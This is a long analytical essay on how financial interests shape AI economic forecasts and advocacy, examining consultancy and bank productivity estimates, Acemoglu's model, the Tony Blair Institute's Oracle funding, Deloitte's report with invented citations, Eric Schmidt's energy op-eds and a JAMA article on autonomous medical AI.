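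Economists who study AI use "exposure" in a similar sense. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) defines it as the working time that current technology could save, and notes that a common test is whether AI would halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality. A job can score highly on this measure but still change very little. If AI drafts a contract in a minute but a lawyer still needs a week to get it approved, the client waits almost as long as before.

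### The firms' latest forecasts

PwC has since replaced its 2017 forecast with one that runs to 2035. According to Crowdfund Insider's *AI Adoption May Boost Global GDP by 15 Percentage Points by 2035*, AI may add 15 percentage points to global output by then. PwC announced the forecast in a press release that also introduced its new logo, which the firm said showed how it "comes together with clients to drive them forward".

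PwC's *Value in motion* explains the new method. Experts from inside and outside the firm developed several scenarios of the future in workshops, and economists then quantified each one. Where published studies gave a range for some quantity, the economists used the high, middle or low end to suit the scenario. This is a reasonable way to explore different futures. But an optimistic scenario will produce a high figure because the economists chose high inputs for it, so the 15 points are not independent evidence that the scenario is likely.

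McKinsey's research institute estimated in November 2025 that AI agents and robots could generate about $2.9 trillion of value a year in the United States by 2030. It also calculated that existing technology could in theory automate 57 per cent of American working hours. In January 2026 two Goldman Sachs economists, Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong, put that share at 25 per cent, as Fortune (2026) reported. Both firms were describing the same workforce within about two months of each other, so the estimate depends heavily on what an analyst counts as automatable.

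Goldman Sachs now expects AI to raise American productivity by 15 per cent once companies have fully adopted it. In a mid-2026 podcast Briggs forecast that this would displace 9 per cent of workers, or 15 million people, over ten years. He expected nearly all of them to find new jobs and the unemployment rate to rise by less than one percentage point in any year. He argued that the American economy creates about 30 million jobs a year, so creating them 5 per cent faster would be enough to employ the displaced workers. That would add 1.5 million jobs a year, or 15 million in a decade, but nothing guarantees that the extra jobs will appear when those workers need them.

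The bank's forecast of the number of displaced workers has also risen. As late as March 2026 it was 6 to 7 per cent of workers, or about 11 million. Both forecasts expected a 15 per cent gain in productivity, so the increase must have come from the assumed link between productivity and displacement. The Miami Herald described that link as a historical pattern in which each 1 per cent gain in productivity from new technology raises the rate of job destruction by about half a percentage point over the next two years. A ratio of 0.43 gives the old forecast and 0.6 gives the new one, so two ratios that both round to about a half produce forecasts 4 million people apart.

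### Acemoglu's much smaller estimate

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel prize-winning economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), circulated a far lower forecast in 2024. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), he estimated the gain in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and equipment. He used a version of Hulten's theorem, which links savings on individual tasks to the productivity of the whole economy. If a task accounts for 1 per cent of an economy's costs and becomes 10 per cent cheaper, productivity rises by about 0.1 per cent.

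Acemoglu's forecast multiplies three estimates. He estimates that about 20 per cent of tasks are exposed to AI, that companies will find it profitable to automate 23 per cent of those within ten years, and that they will save an average of 14.4 per cent on each. The result (0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144) is a productivity gain of about 0.66 per cent over the decade. He also gave a lower figure of 0.53 per cent, which allows for tasks that are hard for AI to learn.

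The table shows his result and what happens to it under other assumptions. The last three rows are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Assumptions | Tasks exposed | Profitable to automate | Cost saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 20% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Faster adoption | 20% | 50% | 14.4% | 1.44% |
| Faster adoption and twice the exposure | 40% | 50% | 14.4% | 2.88% |
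| The same with a 30% saving | 40% | 50% | 30% | 6.00% |

The 23 per cent is probably the weakest of his three inputs. He took it from research by Neil Thompson's laboratory at MIT on computer vision, where a company often needs an expensive system designed for one task. A company can use the same language model for thousands of tasks, so automating each one should cost less.

The formula also counts only savings on tasks that people already do. It leaves out any benefits from faster scientific research or new products that AI makes possible. Many of the more optimistic forecasts depend on such benefits, so a low result from the formula cannot refute them.

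Acemoglu is also committed to a position that his forecast supports. He told Goldman Sachs that he has argued for more than ten years that companies should invest in AI that complements workers, and he forecasts small economic effects from the AI they are actually buying. But readers can see the three numbers behind his forecast and replace any they find implausible. That is much harder with PwC's model, which links seven regions and seven industries.

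### How AI progress since 2024 affects the estimate

AI has become much more capable since Acemoglu chose his inputs. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers carried out more than 60,000 evaluations of AI's output on text-based tasks. In the second quarter of 2024, models succeeded on about 60 per cent of tasks that take a person around an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025 they succeeded on more than 70 per cent, and if the trend continues the figure will reach 88 to 97 per cent by 2030. The tasks were ones that language models could already attempt, and work of barely sufficient quality counted as a success. Even so, more reliable work makes automation worth paying for in more cases, which would raise Acemoglu's 23 per cent.

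The evidence on savings is closer to Acemoglu's figure. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI usually raises productivity by 20 to 60 per cent in controlled studies and by 15 to 30 per cent in most workplace experiments. A worker who produces 15 to 30 per cent more per hour needs 13 to 23 per cent less time for each task. Labour is a little over half the cost of the exposed tasks, so the workplace results imply a total saving of roughly 7 to 13 per cent. Acemoglu's 14.4 per cent is slightly above that range, although experiments with older models may understate what current ones can save.

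Adoption has been slower than technical progress. A revised version of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) reports that in October 2026 Acemoglu acknowledged that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, had arrived faster than he expected. He maintained that companies were still slow to use AI in production. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) cites Danish administrative records showing that using chatbots had only small effects on workers' pay and hours. It also cites German research that associates AI use with higher productivity at firms, though this may be because more productive firms adopt AI sooner.

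In 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the same formula and came to a very different conclusion, as MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains. A survey of forecasts in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) gives their range as 0.68 to 1.3 percentage points a year. Over ten years that adds up to between 7 and 14 per cent, or ten to twenty times Acemoglu's result. The top of the range is close to what PwC and Goldman Sachs expect, so a large forecast is not in itself a sign of a commercial motive.

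*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) gives a still higher estimate, but has a problem with its arithmetic. The paper measured how much better consultants, analysts and managers worked with more powerful models and projected an average productivity gain of 175 per cent. It multiplied this by the 19.9 per cent of tasks that AI can automate and by labour's 57 per cent share of costs to get about 20 per cent over a decade. But a worker who produces 175 per cent more per hour saves 64 per cent of the labour on each task, not 175 per cent. Using 64 per cent lowers the estimate to about 7 per cent. The calculation also assumes that companies will automate every task they can. If they automated only 23 per cent of those tasks, which is Acemoglu's figure, the gain would be about 1.7 per cent.

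Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66 per cent now looks too low, mainly because models have become cheap and flexible enough to make more automation worthwhile. The right figure depends on adoption, which no one has measured well enough to choose between 2 per cent and 10 per cent.

### Forecasts in government papers

In October 2017 the British government published a review it had commissioned on how to expand the country's AI industry. Its authors were Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, who ran the AI company BenevolentTech. In their opening summary, they told ministers that AI could add £630 billion to the economy by 2035 and raise annual growth from 2.5 to 3.9 per cent. They introduced the figure with the words "It has been estimated" and named the source, Accenture, only in a reference.

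PwC compared Accenture's method with its own and reported that Accenture treated AI as an entirely new factor of production, alongside labour and capital, and assumed that AI would achieve half of its technical potential to replace labour. On that basis, Accenture forecast that the United States economy would grow by 4.6 per cent a year by 2035, compared with 2.6 per cent without AI. Only a small part of the gain came from the kind of productivity improvement that Acemoglu measures.

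The *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, which the Indian government think tank NITI Aayog published in June 2018, used Accenture's estimate that AI would raise India's annual growth by 1.3 percentage points by 2035 and named the consultancy in the main text. Indian officials who knew what Accenture sold could therefore allow for its interest, whereas British officials would have had to look up the reference to learn the source of their estimate.

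Consultancy figures also reach officials through policy research. Sytsma and Sousa (2023) open *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Force*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, with the finding that generative AI could contribute trillions of dollars to the global economy by 2040, and they name McKinsey as the source. The rest of their study uses separate data to identify occupations exposed to AI, so it would hardly change if McKinsey's figure were wrong.

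Many government papers probably cite a large forecast at the start to explain why the subject matters, but their recommendations on training, research or data may have quite different origins. Showing that a forecast changed a policy would require evidence from drafts or from the officials involved, not just a citation.

### Findings that do not help sales

Consultancies and banks also publish disappointing results. In PwC's annual survey of chief executives, released in January 2026, 56 per cent reported that AI had brought their companies neither higher revenue nor lower costs, and only 12 per cent reported that it had brought both. PwC could have left the question out. The answer fits poorly with its forecast of a much larger world economy, although poor returns so far do not rule out good ones by 2035.

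PwC also reported that companies with stronger foundations for AI, such as suitable technology and clear rules for its use, were more likely to see financial returns. A chief executive who has gained nothing from AI may conclude that the company needs help with these foundations, and PwC sells that help. A consultancy can therefore profit from reports of failure as well as success, as long as readers blame the failures on how companies use AI and not on AI itself.

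Goldman Sachs has a less obvious interest in reporting bad news about AI. In March 2026 its analysts found no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy, although they found gains of about 30 per cent in two areas of work. Fortune (2026) reported that they also expected the largest technology companies to invest $667 billion that year, 62 per cent more than in 2025. A bank that hopes to help finance such investment would presumably prefer to report that it was already paying off.

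The bank's 2026 podcast on AI and jobs also featured two of its critics, Acemoglu and Thompson, alongside Briggs. Acemoglu expected net job losses of less than 2 to 4 per cent within five years, and larger losses later if companies kept investing in AI that replaces workers. Briggs did not expect any permanent losses. For clients who invest, hearing this disagreement is more useful than hearing a single confident forecast.

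### Deloitte's refund to the Australian government

In October 2025 the consultancy Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee for a report to Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. The department had paid about A$440,000 for a review of the computer system that helps penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited publications that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, in which it disclosed that its staff had used a generative AI model for some of the work. The department said the report's findings and recommendations had not changed.

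The errors were a serious failure of quality, but they do not suggest a conflict of interest. The invented references did not favour a product that Deloitte sold or a conclusion that would bring it more work. Deloitte saved effort by using AI and not checking the results, but every contractor has an interest in saving effort, and that interest leads to careless work more than to slanted work. Deloitte would have had a conflict if it had built the welfare system it was reviewing, or hoped to win the contract to replace it.

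The remedies differ as well. Checking Deloitte's references uncovered a fictitious publication, which a statement of the firm's financial interests would not have helped anyone find. The same check would not reveal how much of PwC's $15.7 trillion forecast depends on scores from 1 to 5.

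## The Tony Blair Institute and its largest donor

The Tony Blair Institute for Global Change is a not-for-profit think tank that the former British prime minister set up in 2016. It publishes policy papers and advises governments in more than 45 countries. Its largest donor is Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle, an American company that sells databases, cloud computing and health-record systems. The institute urges governments to link their data and adopt AI quickly, and Oracle sells much of what they would need to do so.

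### Ellison's donations and Oracle's contracts

Ellison's personal foundation has given or pledged the institute at least £257 million since 2021, according to Geoghegan and Bulman (2025), in *Inside the Tony Blair Institute*. Their article came from an investigation by Lighthouse Reports and Democracy for Sale. Lighthouse Reports' *Blair and the Billionaire* (2025) divides the money into $130 million for 2021 to 2023 and $218 million in later pledges. The first sum averages about $43 million a year, equivalent to 30 per cent of the institute's turnover in 2023. The institute describes Ellison as just one of many major funders, which may be true, but few organisations could easily replace 30 per cent of their income.

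The institute's turnover in 2023 was $145.3 million, or roughly £117 million. Policy Exchange and the Institute for Public Policy Research, two prominent British think tanks, had incomes of about £4.3 million in 2023–24. The gap is partly because the institute's turnover includes its work for foreign governments. Ellison's money also helped it grow from about 200 staff to more than 900. Its highest salary rose from $400,000 in 2018 to $1.26 million in 2023, though Blair takes no salary.

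Oracle earned £1.1 billion from the British public sector between the start of 2022 and September 2025, according to the procurement analysts Tussell. Oracle therefore has a lot at stake in British decisions about data. The total is not evidence that the institute's influence on Labour brought Oracle business, because about two-thirds of the period fell before Labour took office in July 2024.

Companies also pay the institute. Amin and Geoghegan (2026), in *Tony Blair Institute's $25,000 corporate network "smells like cash for access"*, obtained internal documents about a membership scheme that costs at least $25,000 a year and offers networking at party conferences. Members include Microsoft, Amazon and the drug company AstraZeneca. The institute planned 21 events for Labour's 2026 conference, with 14 ministers speaking. It told audiences when a company had "supported" an event but not that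 the company was a paying member. The institute replied that this was ordinary sponsorship to cover costs, that it did not lobby for members and that it had a rigorous independence policy.

### The health data proposals

The National Health Service (NHS) holds records on almost everyone in Britain, some dating to 1948. Researchers and drug companies want to use them, but thousands of organisations control the data, and approval can take months or years. The institute's May 2024 paper *A New National Purpose* (Kakkad, Mökander and colleagues, 2024) proposed "two radical actions": creating a single point of access for researchers, and placing it outside the NHS in a commercial company owned 70 per cent by the public sector and 30 per cent by private investors.

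They argued for leaving the NHS because most NHS bodies cannot carry unspent money into the next year, and one that earns a surplus may have its budget cut. Earlier data projects had also disappeared in reorganisations. Patrick Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser who was then a counsellor to the institute, wrote the foreword. He became Labour's science minister that July.

Kakkad and colleagues wrote that the new company in the second proposal would "not hold the actual data", which would stay with the bodies that already controlled it. Geoghegan and Bulman misread the proposal as hosting all NHS data outside the health service, which makes it sound more drastic than it was.

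The government announced a Health Data Research Service in April 2025 and later included it in its ten-year health plan, according to NHS England's *Health Data Research Service*. Wellcome's *National data service will simplify access to health data for research* covers the service's funding.

| | Institute's proposal | Government's service |
|---|---|---|
| Access | One point of access for researchers | One secure gateway for researchers |
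| Location | A commercial company outside the NHS | Hosted by Wellcome, a medical research charity |
| Money | At least £150 million from outside government, with industry as part-owner | Up to £500 million from government and £100 million from Wellcome |

The first recommendation therefore appears in the plan almost unchanged. The second appears only in part. The government looked outside the NHS for a host but announced no investment from industry.

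The institute had good access while officials were drawing up the plan. Less than two months after the election, the health department invited in Charlotte Refsum, the institute's director of health policy, and asked her to help design a public consultation on patients' data. She then joined the working group on data and technology, though Digital Health's *Members of data and tech group for 10 year health plan revealed* lists her among many others, including hospital managers, a family doctor, charities and a Danish official.

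The group's advice did not particularly suit Oracle, so if Refsum was there to promote the company, she did not succeed. A Tony Blair Institute paper from August 2024, with Refsum as lead author, had called for a digital health record for every citizen in England. According to Geoghegan and Bulman, the paper found "good reasons" to build it on a system that Oracle already ran. It described the alternative, a data platform supplied by Oracle's rival Palantir, as controversial and slow to make progress. That description was fair, since campaigners did object to Palantir, but it also favoured the donor's company. The co-chairs' report, the UK government's *10 Year Health Plan working group* (2025), backed a single patient record and a research service. It also recommended much greater use of the Palantir platform and spending political capital to overcome the objections.

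### The National Data Library

In February 2025 Blair interviewed Ellison on stage at the World Governments Summit in Dubai and asked what governments should do about AI. Ellison answered that a country should first unify all its data so that an AI model could use it. As an example, he said the NHS had valuable data but that it was too "fragmented". Agência Pública, a Brazilian newsroom that took part in the investigation, noted that neither man mentioned the donations. The reporters found them in the institute's accounts and in American non-profit records, but an audience in Dubai was unlikely to look there.

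Two weeks later the institute published a report on how to build a National Data Library, which would make public data easier to use for research and AI. It called Britain's data infrastructure "fragmented and unfit for purpose". Geoghegan and Bulman present this as an echo of Ellison. The timing looks bad, but two weeks is very little time to research and write a policy report. Kakkad and colleagues had already called NHS data "fragmented" nine months before Dubai, and researchers with no link to Oracle commonly use the word too.

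Labour had already promised a National Data Library in its 2024 manifesto, so the library was not the institute's invention. *Tony Blair Institute backs National Data Library* (Horton, 2025) reported the institute's paper as support for a government plan. But the manifesto did not say what the library would be. Some people wanted government data to be available for training AI models, while others wanted to pool as little as possible to protect privacy. The institute had a chance to influence that choice. Blair stressed the library's importance in a private meeting with Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, and in May 2025 Kyle sent his officials the institute's "initial scoping work" and told them to work with it.

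### Institute staff inside government

Tom Westgarth, a policy adviser at the institute, spent eleven months in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) while the institute paid his salary. He joined the small team working on the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for expanding the use of AI in Britain. Such a secondment gives a department free expertise, but it also gives the employer early knowledge of policy and a role in carrying it out. The institute said the arrangement was public knowledge because Westgarth had announced it.

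Westgarth probably had little influence on the plan's recommendations. DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025) shows that Clifford, who led the review behind the plan, finished that job on 3 September 2024, and Westgarth arrived in November. He could have affected the final text, since the government did not publish the plan until January 2025, but his professional profile mentions advice on delivering it.

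Other people have moved in both directions. openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* reported that the Ellison Institute of Technology, a separate research company in Oxford that Ellison funds, had also placed someone in the department. DSIT (2026) records that its head of AI incubation left the civil service on 31 March 2026 and joined the Tony Blair Institute as an AI engineer on 13 April. The prospect of such a job is a secondary interest for officials who deal with the institute.

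### What former staff said, and the institute's replies

The reporters spent four months interviewing 29 current and former employees, most of whom spoke anonymously, and used freedom of information laws to obtain government documents. Former staff described joint retreats with Oracle, regular calls between the two organisations, and Oracle employees who booked meetings to "scope out opportunities" in the countries the institute advised. One said the work had come to feel like "tech sales". Two recalled that passages about risks began to disappear from their draft reports. Marvin Akuagwuagwu, a data analyst, said senior colleagues dismissed his concerns about power supply and cybersecurity in African countries.

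Twenty-nine people are a small fraction of those who have worked at the institute, and unhappy employees are more likely to talk to journalists. Democracy for Sale also depends on paying readers, who may enjoy stories about Blair's wealthy friends. *Tony's minor tantrum* (Geoghegan, 2026) reported that when Democracy for Sale sent more questions in September 2026, the institute refused to answer and accused it of a "partisan anti-TBI agenda". But some of the evidence does not depend on anonymous testimony. One director, Awo Ablo, came to sit on the boards of both the institute and Oracle. The institute's financial documents show that it offered technology-related support to one in five of the countries it worked in during 2020 and to more than four in five in 2022.

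The institute says it is a separate entity from Oracle and does not promote the commercial interests of Oracle or any other technology provider. It says that it works with such companies because it believes in technology, and that client governments choose their own suppliers. Its chief policy strategist, Benedict Macon-Cooney, said there was "no conflict of interest, and donations are ringfenced".

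Ringfencing restricts a donation to an agreed purpose. This could stop Ellison's money from paying for a particular British paper, but it cannot remove the conflict of interest. A donation for work in Africa frees other income for work in London, and managers still want the donor to give again. Macon-Cooney may be right that the money has never changed a recommendation, but he is wrong that there is no conflict, because the institute advises governments on data systems and its largest donor founded a company that sells them.

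### The institute's own AI products

In July 2024 the institute published *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce*, which estimated that AI could at least partly automate more than 40 per cent of public employees' tasks. Its researchers had thousands of tasks to assess, so they used GPT-4, the model then behind ChatGPT, to rate which ones AI could help with. A language model's ratings are weak evidence of what AI can do unless someone checks them, although human judgement, which Goldman Sachs's economists relied on for a similar exercise, is also fallible. The institute could have checked the ratings by asking civil servants to try a random sample of the tasks with AI. The method gave Oracle no obvious advantage, though a high estimate suited an organisation that was urging governments to adopt AI.

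The institute has since begun to develop its own AI tools. Geoghegan, Bulman and Ramalho da Silva report in *Blair bids to build own AI tools to rival Palantir* that its "AI Incubator" is building products on existing language models to help political leaders make decisions, and that the institute hopes to sell them to governments, particularly in the Gulf. One product would advise leaders on whether they were delivering their policies. Former employees said the products were unfinished and doubted that a think tank could compete with technology companies. The institute declined to comment.

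These plans give the institute a more direct interest than Ellison's donations do. In September 2026 Blair urged governments to use AI in making policy (Harding, 2026, *AI must be at heart of intelligence operations, says Tony Blair*). He has believed in the technology for years and may well be right about its uses. But if governments follow his advice, they will want the kind of product his institute is trying to sell.

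### Whether the donor bought the views or chose them

The large shift towards technology between 2020 and 2022 is the best evidence that Ellison's money changed the institute. It began soon after the donations did, and staff say that consultants from McKinsey took senior posts and clashed with colleagues from humanitarian work. But the pandemic was also pushing governments towards digital services in those years. The institute's general enthusiasm for AI doesn't prove that the money had an influence either, since plenty of people share it without being paid. A better test would be to compare the institute's papers from before and after 2021 on questions where Oracle's interests differ from those of other technology companies, such as open-source software or the danger of depending on one supplier. If the institute used to warn about that danger and then stopped, the money would be a likely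 reason. Drafts with tracked changes could show who removed the passages about risk and why.

Blair's views seem to be older than the donations. His government launched a programme in 2002 to give NHS patients electronic records, nearly twenty years before Ellison's foundation began its large gifts. The AI Incubator also suggests that Blair is sincere. According to the reporters' sources, Ellison planned to pay for it but changed his mind, and the institute funded it from elsewhere in its budget. Ellison may have found a famous politician who already agreed with him. Letters and grant proposals from before the first large donation would show what Ellison expected in return.

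Both explanations could be true, because one concerns Blair and the other his institute. Ellison could have chosen Blair for his existing beliefs, and the money could still have changed whom the institute hired and what its staff felt free to write. Choosing which author to fund can also distort public debate without changing anyone's mind, much as selective publication does. If a donor makes one think tank many times larger than its rivals, ministers will hear its views more often, even if nobody there changes what they write to please him.

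The third possibility is that the government wanted these policies anyway, and the evidence for this is strong in the case of the health data service. Kakkad and colleagues themselves recount that earlier governments had twice tried to collect family doctors' records centrally. The first scheme ended in 2016 after more than a million patients opted out, and protests delayed the second in 2021. According to HDR UK's *Independent review maps a route to transform the UK's health data system* (2024), England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, and two other senior officials also commissioned an independent review of health data from Cathie Sudlow, a medical researcher. Her central recommendation was a national data service. In a response reproduced by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), Whitty promised to use her findings to plan one.

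HDR UK's *A defining moment* (2025) credits Sudlow's review for the government's decision. HDR UK, a health data research body, has its own interest in that account because it supported the review and Sudlow is its former chief scientist. Her review also appeared six months after the institute's paper, so she could have borrowed from it. But support for easier access went well beyond the institute. Rory Collins, the head of UK Biobank, which holds health data on half a million volunteers, admired the aim of the institute's paper and proposed a simpler solution, centralising England's records inside the NHS.

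The government would therefore probably have created a single point of access to health data without the institute. It is less clear whether it would have created the National Data Library, because Labour promised the library after taking advice from institute staff while in opposition, and officials later worked from the institute's document. Successive drafts of the government's plans would help show how much influence the institute had, especially any drafts from before Refsum's first meeting or Kyle's email. If those early drafts already contained the institute's proposals, its influence was small.

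Ministers turned down some of the institute's proposals, including its most distinctive idea, that industry should part-own the health data company. This suggests that the institute could not dictate policy. Geoghegan and Bulman do not identify any British contract that Oracle won because of the institute's advice, and they say there is no suggestion of illegality.

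## Opinion articles by authors with a stake in AI

An op-ed is an opinion article in a news outlet by someone outside its staff. Executives and investors like op-eds because they can present their argument to readers without a reporter quoting a critic. Experiments have tested whether op-eds persuade people.

### How an op-ed reaches print

The author, or someone who works for the author, usually sends an editor a pitch or a finished draft, though editors also invite articles. Busy executives rarely write alone. Dhawan (2026), in *AI writing is A-ok if you’re a billionaire*, points out that public figures have always had speechwriters, researchers and ghostwriters. At a company, the helper often works in public relations, so the employer may influence an article published under one person's name. The editor then cuts the article, queries facts, writes a headline and adds a line or two about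 the author.

The line describing an opinion article's author is often the only place where a reader could learn of a conflict of interest, but it is usually there to show why the author deserves the space. Paul Gigot, who edits the opinion pages of *The Wall Street Journal*, said in August 2026 that what mattered was an original argument from an author with "the standing and credibility to make it". An AI executive's job provides that standing but also creates a conflict of interest. Descriptions of authors tend to list past jobs rather than shareholdings, because a past job at Google impresses readers more than a shareholding does.

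When an article is syndicated, or supplied to many outlets, each outlet can change the headline and the author's description. These changes can remove a disclosure or introduce a mistake. Newspapers have no standard declaration form like the one medical journals use.

### Eric Schmidt's article on energy

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has invested in AI, advised the American government on it and written about it for years. In December 2024 he published *We Need Energy for AI, and AI for Energy* (Schmidt, 2024) through Project Syndicate, which distributes commentaries to news outlets worldwide. He argued that AI companies would run short of electricity without government help, and called letting this happen "an act of national self-harm". He wanted faster permits for power lines, which take about ten years to build in the United States. He also wanted new rules for nuclear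 reactors, investment in fusion and energy deals with allies such as Canada and Japan.

Schmidt had a large secondary interest in this advice. In May 2021, Anthropic named him among the investors in its first big funding round, and in October 2026 Fortune put his windfall from the company at $20 billion. AI companies need a lot of electricity, so their shareholders gain if governments help make it plentiful.

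The Indian business newspaper *Mint* carried Schmidt's article on 1 January 2025, and so did interest.co.nz, a New Zealand financial news site. The table compares how the syndicate, the New Zealand site and, for a later article, *Fortune* described him.

| Outlet | Description of Schmidt | What a reader would not learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Project Syndicate, author page | Former head of Google; chair of the Special Competitive Studies Project | He founded the project himself, and he had invested in Anthropic |
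| interest.co.nz, note under the article | Former head of Google; chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence | He no longer held the second post, and he had invested in Anthropic |
| *Fortune*, caption in March 2026 | Co-founder and chairman of Bolt; former head of Google | Bolt is an energy and data-centre company |

Project Syndicate's *Eric Schmidt* page makes it sound as if the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that makes recommendations on American competitiveness, had appointed him. In his written statement to the Senate, *The AI-Enabled Future of U.S. National Security*, Schmidt said he had founded the non-profit.

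The note under Schmidt's article on interest.co.nz contained a worse mistake. It implied that he still chaired the national commission, which had advised the American government, but a biography from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences dates his chairmanship to 2019 to 2021. New Zealand readers would have thought he held an official position when he was a private investor. One reader commented that Schmidt had "a vested interest in the tech" and was now advising on its deployment. The reader had probably inferred the vested interest from Schmidt's career at Google and the advisory role from the outdated note. Neither the article nor the note mentioned his investment in Anthropic.

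The article's boldest demand, that the country's energy supply at least double by the time data centres' electricity use has doubled, does not follow from its figures. Schmidt wrote that data centres used about 3 per cent of American electricity and that this share would more than double in five to ten years. But if they go from 3 units in every hundred to 6, the country needs only about 3 per cent more electricity. Schmidt gave another reason to build more, citing a Princeton study which found that the United States may need to triple its transmission capacity to stop adding carbon to the atmosphere by 2050. That argument is about climate change and would hold without AI.

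The exaggeration serves the interests of an investor in AI, but enthusiasts who own no shares make similar mistakes. Many people with no stake in AI also want faster permits for power lines. Schmidt's framing may matter more than the arithmetic error. He presented electricity for AI as a matter of US national interest and security, and did not discuss how this construction would affect household electricity bills.

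In April 2025, Schmidt testified on the same subject before a House of Representatives committee (*Converting Energy into Intelligence*, 2025). Later that year he co-founded Bolt. Fortune (2026) quoted his explanation that energy, not algorithms, was the biggest bottleneck facing AI. Bolt did not yet exist in December 2024, so he could not have disclosed it then.

*Eric Schmidt: big tech should power its own AI ambitions* (Schmidt, 2026) opens with electricity bills, which had become a political problem by March 2026. Schmidt noted that most data centres draw on the public grid and argued that technology companies should supply their own power. The idea was popular, and President Trump had already summoned companies to discuss the problem. It is also good for a business like Bolt, which develops energy and sites for data centres. The caption in *Fortune* named Bolt, a real improvement on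 earlier descriptions of Schmidt, but didn't explain what the company does. Readers who had never heard of it, or who confused it with the European taxi app of the same name, would have needed that explanation to see the connection.

### The JAMA article on autonomous AI

In mid-August 2026 the medical journal *JAMA* published an opinion piece, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* Its four authors predicted that AI working without a doctor would probably be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030, and argued that doctors who check the AI's work will tend to make it worse. *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, an angry article in the Australian doctors' newspaper The Medical Republic, says the four also wanted regulators to stop insisting on a human in the loop.

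At least three of the authors had a financial interest in the subject. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online primary care company that uses AI. If regulators allowed AI to treat patients alone, a company like Curai could see more patients with fewer doctors. Neal Khosla's father, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, has invested in Curai and was one of the first investors in OpenAI. The lead author, Ezekiel Emanuel, is a professor of health policy at the University of Pennsylvania and a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, which invests in healthcare companies. The fourth, Abe Baker-Butler, works for Emanuel as a researcher.

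*JAMA* disclosed these interests, and the authors' declarations were very detailed. Prasad, an oncologist who has often criticised payments to doctors, noticed that they included a fee Emanuel had received for a hospital talk. "Disclosing everything means hiding what's relevant," he complained. The Medical Republic accepted that readers could see the authors' biographies, but objected that *JAMA* had not explained how their interests might have biased the article. Both criticisms are fair. A sentence at the top saying that one author runs a company offering this kind of care, and that another has invested in it, would have informed readers better than a long list.

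The article was an opinion piece that reviewed other people's studies. According to The Medical Republic, however, *JAMA*'s press release called it a "peer-reviewed study", *Forbes* called it "new research", and Khosla Ventures, Vinod Khosla's firm, also promoted the coverage as research. As soon as the article came out, Vinod Khosla asked on social media whether the game was "mostly over" for human doctors, which went well beyond "some, maybe many". In September 2026, Emanuel and a co-author made the case again in *Autonomous AI will beat AI-assisted physicians at some medical tasks by 2030*, written for the health news site STAT.

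### Whether the JAMA argument holds up

The claim that a doctor can make a good AI worse is logically sound. Medical Economics quotes the authors' general rule that once AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it also beats the two together. Suppose an AI system diagnoses 95 patients out of 100 correctly. A doctor reviews its answers, corrects two of the five mistakes and wrongly overrules four of the correct answers. The pair get 93 right, two fewer than the AI alone. Now suppose a weaker system gets 80 right and the doctor performs at about the same rates, correcting eight of the 20 mistakes and wrongly overruling three of the correct answers. The pair get 85 right, five more than the AI alone. Whether the doctor helps therefore depends on how often AI errs with real patients and how well doctors can tell its mistakes from its correct answers.

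The evidence on real patients is thin. Southwick's interview with one of the authors, *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), includes the cardiologist Eric Topol's objection that the studies did not come from real-world medicine and that the argument "remains unproven". Emanuel largely agreed, saying that few of the studies had taken place in real clinical situations. He blamed the lack of rules for approving autonomous AI, paying for it and assigning liability when it goes wrong. He wanted the article to get people working on those rules. They would benefit patients if he is right about the technology, and they would also open a market for his co-authors.

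Critics focused on the information an AI system is given. In most studies, a doctor has already written up a confusing patient as a tidy case, which removes much of the difficulty. A reader who replied to Prasad's post cited a study of 2,400 real patients in which models did far worse when they had to gather the information themselves. However, that study tested open models from 2023, and current ones are much stronger.

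In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), Robert Wachter, a doctor who has written a book on AI in medicine, published a reply by Emanuel and Baker-Butler. He had agreed that AI often beats doctors on a curated set of facts, but had cited an Oxford study in which people without medical training did badly when they used AI to diagnose a case. Emanuel and Baker-Butler made the good objection that these people were not patients but were passing on someone else's symptoms. One participant turned "the worst headache" of a patient's life into a "bad headache".

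They then chose two studies to cite. In the first, expert doctors rated how well Google's medical AI and human physicians drew out the complaints of actors playing patients. The doctors rated 97 per cent of the AI's consultations favourably, compared with 50 per cent of the physicians'. The second study covered 461 real online visits and found that the AI's treatment recommendations were better than those of physicians who had seen both the patient and the AI's advice. This study is more impressive because the patients were real. But Google built the AI in the first study, and K Health, whose AI was tested in the second, paid for that study. Readers who knew about all the Khoslas' investments would still not know that the evidence in the reply came from other companies with the same interest.

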